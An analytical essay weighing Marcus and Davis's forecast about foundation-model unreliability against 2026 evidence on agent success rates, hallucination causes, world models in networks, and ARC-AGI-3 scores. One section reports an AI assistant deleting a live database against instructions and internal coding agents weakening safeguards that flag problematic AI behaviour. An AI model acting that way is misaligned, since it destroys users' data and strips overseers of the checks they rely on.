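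Much of the work that companies now give to agents takes hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents used by the company's own researchers completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

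OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned which jobs agents are good at, the success rate would rise even with the same agents, which would make the doubling a poor measure of how much the models improved. The figures also don't show whether an agent that completed a task would complete it again.

Even at 46%, the agents are clearly worth having. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the median researcher in a survey of 101 would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to have them for three months. Researchers at OpenAI still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one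 human intervention. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable if nobody does.

### False answers and overstepped instructions

Most people who use these models ask them questions, and the most common danger is a false answer that looks true. Rabanser and colleagues report that when Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, the concern people raised most often was unreliability, including made-up facts and the work of checking for them. The survey measures how much people worry, so it can't be turned into an error rate for ordinary use. The benchmark results can't be either, because nobody chose the questions to match what people ordinarily ask.

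Individual cases at least show that the problem is real. New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice in 2024. Experts face the same problem. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day it revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument. OpenAI had also released formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

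These are failures of competence, in which the system tried to do what somebody wanted and got it wrong. An agent can also competently do something that nobody authorised. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes reported. Weakening a safeguard takes some skill, so a more capable agent could do more damage this way.

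Marcus and Davis had competence in mind, and nearly all their examples are of models that get things wrong. But they also listed the ability to represent and reason about human values as a requirement, and people cannot trust an agent that ignores the limits of its instructions. Both kinds of failure are therefore relevant to the forecast, although higher accuracy would fix only the first kind.

### Was Marcus right about reliability?

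In November 2026, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that he had warned about the unreliability of LLMs and that "a raft of studies" showing poor returns on investment "seems to bear that out". He writes mainly about the finances of AI companies and does not mention the 2021 essay. He adds that the systems are still poor at following instructions. He grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

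Poor returns are weak evidence of unreliability, because a company can lose money on a dependable tool that costs too much or that its staff haven't yet learned to use. The Princeton results support Marcus much better than the investment studies do, because they measure the unreliability he warned about.

The case against the forecast starts with how fast models are improving. The Rundown AI reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on publicly available models. Accuracy and reliability are different, but a model that becomes accurate enough also becomes reliable. Raising the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 99% raises the chance of eight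 successes in a row from 43% to 92%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving on to harder ones. Their reply is sound for agents in general, but someone who needs one particular task done only has to wait until models are good enough at that task.

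People are also using agents more and more. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a shift from chat and web search to delegated work, with use of OpenAI's Codex accelerating. This is good evidence that agents are useful but weaker evidence that they are reliable, because programmers can review the code before using it.

How reliable the models seem depends on what they are compared with, and people also make plenty of mistakes on simple questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Its makers have crossed out their earlier statement that this beat every model they had tested. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) includes a question about where Chicago is after someone facing it turns right. When the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong, the second answers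 were only moderately consistent with the first.

Experts do not always do better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to challenge AI, and found 16 official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews studies of human examiners. In one, 28 people graded computing students' work using the same marking guide. They hardly agreed with each other, or even with their own earlier grades when they marked the work again. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

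These comparisons are another reason not to hold models to the essay's file-system standard, but they are weaker evidence that models are as trustworthy as people. We can safely assume that a person who can prove a difficult theorem can also count coffee mugs, and we rely on such assumptions when deciding how closely to supervise someone. With current models, that assumption sometimes fails. A model's mistakes can also reach many businesses at once because of the homogenization that the Stanford group described, whereas two examiners who disagree at least alert somebody to the problem.

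## Whether the failures come from a lack of understanding

Marcus and Davis argue that foundation models are unreliable because they lack certain foundations, above all a world model. This explanation is right only if the models do lack a world model and that lack causes their failures.

A failure alone doesn't show whether a model lacks understanding. A chess player who knows how a bishop moves may still overlook one on the far side of the board. A network can likewise contain the right information and not use it, as Zhou and colleagues found when they disabled the parts that interfered with its handling of "not". Success doesn't settle the question either, since Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without any theory of gravity. More useful evidence comes from examining how a model reaches its answers, or from tasks on which a shortcut and real understanding would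 give different results.

### Scale, guessing and other suspects

Another explanation is that the early models were too small and had too little training, and Alexander's retests in 2022 seemed to support it. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply. He said that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely, but he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the lack of cognitive models had been fixed. He attributed the improvement mainly to more data about how people use words. Both men would expect later models to make fewer errors, so a falling error rate can't settle their disagreement.

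Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on understanding. They start from a model that has learned only from true statements. To produce true statements of its own, it must in effect be able to tell true from false, and they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid ÷ false) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would wrongly sort statements into true and false, in a test where half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. "Valid ÷ false" is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration and is usually small after pretraining.

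Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from what it has learned about other people. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result doesn't depend on predicting the next word or on any particular type of network.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average a loss of 0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers who compete on such benchmarks end up with models that guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to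 give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three tries.

This explains invented facts well, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 treated grape juice as deadly. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that arise because a model is badly suited to a pattern that does exist, such as errors in counting letters. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Marcus and Davis's explanation fits these errors much better than it fits invented facts such as birthdays.

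*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects other proposed causes, including human errors in the training data, the biases of the people who rate answers, and an attention mechanism whose focus is spread too thinly on complex tasks. Some researchers also blame learning from text without acting in the world, which Malik worried about in 2021. It seems unlikely that a single cause explains all of these failures.

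### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test that distinguishes predicting data well from understanding what produces it. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means every prediction is exact.

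Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned something like this law should quickly learn to predict forces. The researchers fine-tuned theirs on a small sample of true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on many more systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

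Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers asked one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the same moves were legal on the board it produced. It had learned little more about the board than its training task required, which is close to what Marcus and Davis mean by a shortcut.

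Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) fixed the failure with gravity in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were next to each other. They gave a network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. When this network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), which is how Kepler described orbits, but when it was given only two, it encoded the gravitational force (R² of about 0.999), as in Newton's account.

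So a general-purpose network can acquire a world model, and small design choices affect which one. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and tried two positions because Newton's law needs only two. They also measured whether the information was present in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network used it on a new task.

Although the Newtonian network had the deeper model, it was less reliable at predicting familiar orbits far ahead, because an error in one of two positions affects the prediction more than an error in one of a hundred. Liu and colleagues suspect that it would do better on orbits unlike any in its training, but they didn't test this. These networks were also small and learned only about orbits. A large language model is trained on far more varied data, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a map of the world inside one.

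### Should you walk to return a rental car?

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight language models on 100 brainteasers, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one question, somebody who has to return a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, with 80.3% of its answers correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, with 39.7% each.

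Tang thinks the models know that the car has to be there, but that the short distance triggers the usual advice to walk. Tang infers this from the wrong answers, since the benchmark doesn't check separately what the models know. If Tang is right, the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Marcus and Davis could still count that knowledge as missing, because they require knowledge to be "accessible and reusable". But that reading makes their claim almost impossible to refute, since nearly any mistake would then show a lack of understanding.

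The scores somewhat support the view that more training helps. GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, 31 points more than GPT-4o. Size alone seems to matter less, since GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was only three points behind the much larger Opus 4.6 when neither used extended reasoning.

These results are fairly rough. Tang collected the traps from known failures and had no human comparison group. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. With three runs, there are only 15 answers per model for each kind of trap. GPT-5.4 scored about 27 points lower on everyday physics with extended reasoning, but that is a difference of four answers.

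### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether a system can build a world model. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this set of 135 small games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

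The table shows how scores changed in 2026. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The public games are open to everyone, and ARC Prize keeps the semi-private ones for official tests.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
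| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with better memory | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's, with better memory | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays to explain the first two scores. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never concluded that it should turn the container first. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also completed one level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level happened to be forgiving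 of the mistake, but Opus never recovered on the next level, which was not.

These replays are some of the best evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation, because they connect particular false theories to particular failures. But some of the later trouble came from the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record as it grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the same network's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Marcus and Davis's cognitive model includes a running history of what has happened, so changing the software settings supplied part of what was missing.

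The Schema harness requires a model to write each game's rules as a program, which serves as an explicit world model. The model checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). This raised existing models' scores above 95%, although games that scored below 80% got a second run with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better score counted. Schema also changes how the models plan, so the explicit world model may not account for all of the improvement.

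GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did not need to be told to write programs. In the standard harness, it kept notes in a compact shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of a game's moving parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls these notes symbolic world models and finds them more precise than other models' notes. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

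The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different harnesses. In the standard harness, the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

### Vindication, but for whom?

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building and manipulating symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He said his comments were very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the ability would prove, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

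Marcus has a good case that world models matter. On ARC-AGI-3, models with false theories of a game failed, and models that wrote down accurate rules did extremely well.

But the essay also presented untrustworthy systems as the inevitable result of foundation models' shortcuts, and Astra appears to be a descendant of those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, alignment and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In 2022 Marcus saw no reason to think that newer versions were acquiring cognitive models, but four years later a model from the same line was writing them down. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so OpenAI may have added something it hasn't described. Unless it did, Astra is strong evidence that further training can supply at least part of what Marcus and Davis thought these models would skip.

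It is less clear that world models make a system reliable in general. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to learn the rules, which never change at random. Outside such games, Astra's record is mixed. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on one knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, but that it got worse at banking support and reasoning over long texts. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still failed some of Google's easy questions when it had to answer them consistently.

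Marcus could fairly reply that a model of a small game doesn't help Astra serve a bank customer, and that Astra may lack a good model of banking. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that Astra may instead invent facts because it still guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. The two explanations call for different remedies, and an overall hallucination rate doesn't show which one applies.

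### Neurosymbolic or still a foundation model?

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling isn't enough and that neurosymbolic systems are the most promising path to robust reasoning. They also call the approach a "broad church", which makes it hard to say whether Astra counts as neurosymbolic.

A system can be both a foundation model and neurosymbolic, because "foundation model" describes how developers train and use a model, while "neurosymbolic" describes what a system is made of. Reasoning training on its own doesn't make a model neurosymbolic, because it adjusts the parameters of the same network and adds no explicit rules. Astra's shorthand is a borderline case because it consists of symbols, but the network has to interpret them, and nothing outside the network ensures that it follows its own rules. Written notes alone don't make a system neurosymbolic,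 or GPT-3 would have qualified whenever it wrote out a sum step by step.

Programs are different, because a computer executes them exactly. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. This combination of neural network and programs is neurosymbolic in any ordinary sense, and so is Schema. OpenAI's memory harness isn't, at least going by the available description, because it preserves and condenses the model's reasoning without adding rules for the games.

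The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This matters for the essay's claims about what foundation models can do "on their own", but what the added software contributes also matters. A calculator does part of the task, but a better memory still leaves the model to work out the game itself. PRO-LONG falls in between because it supplied a place to run programs that Astra wrote.
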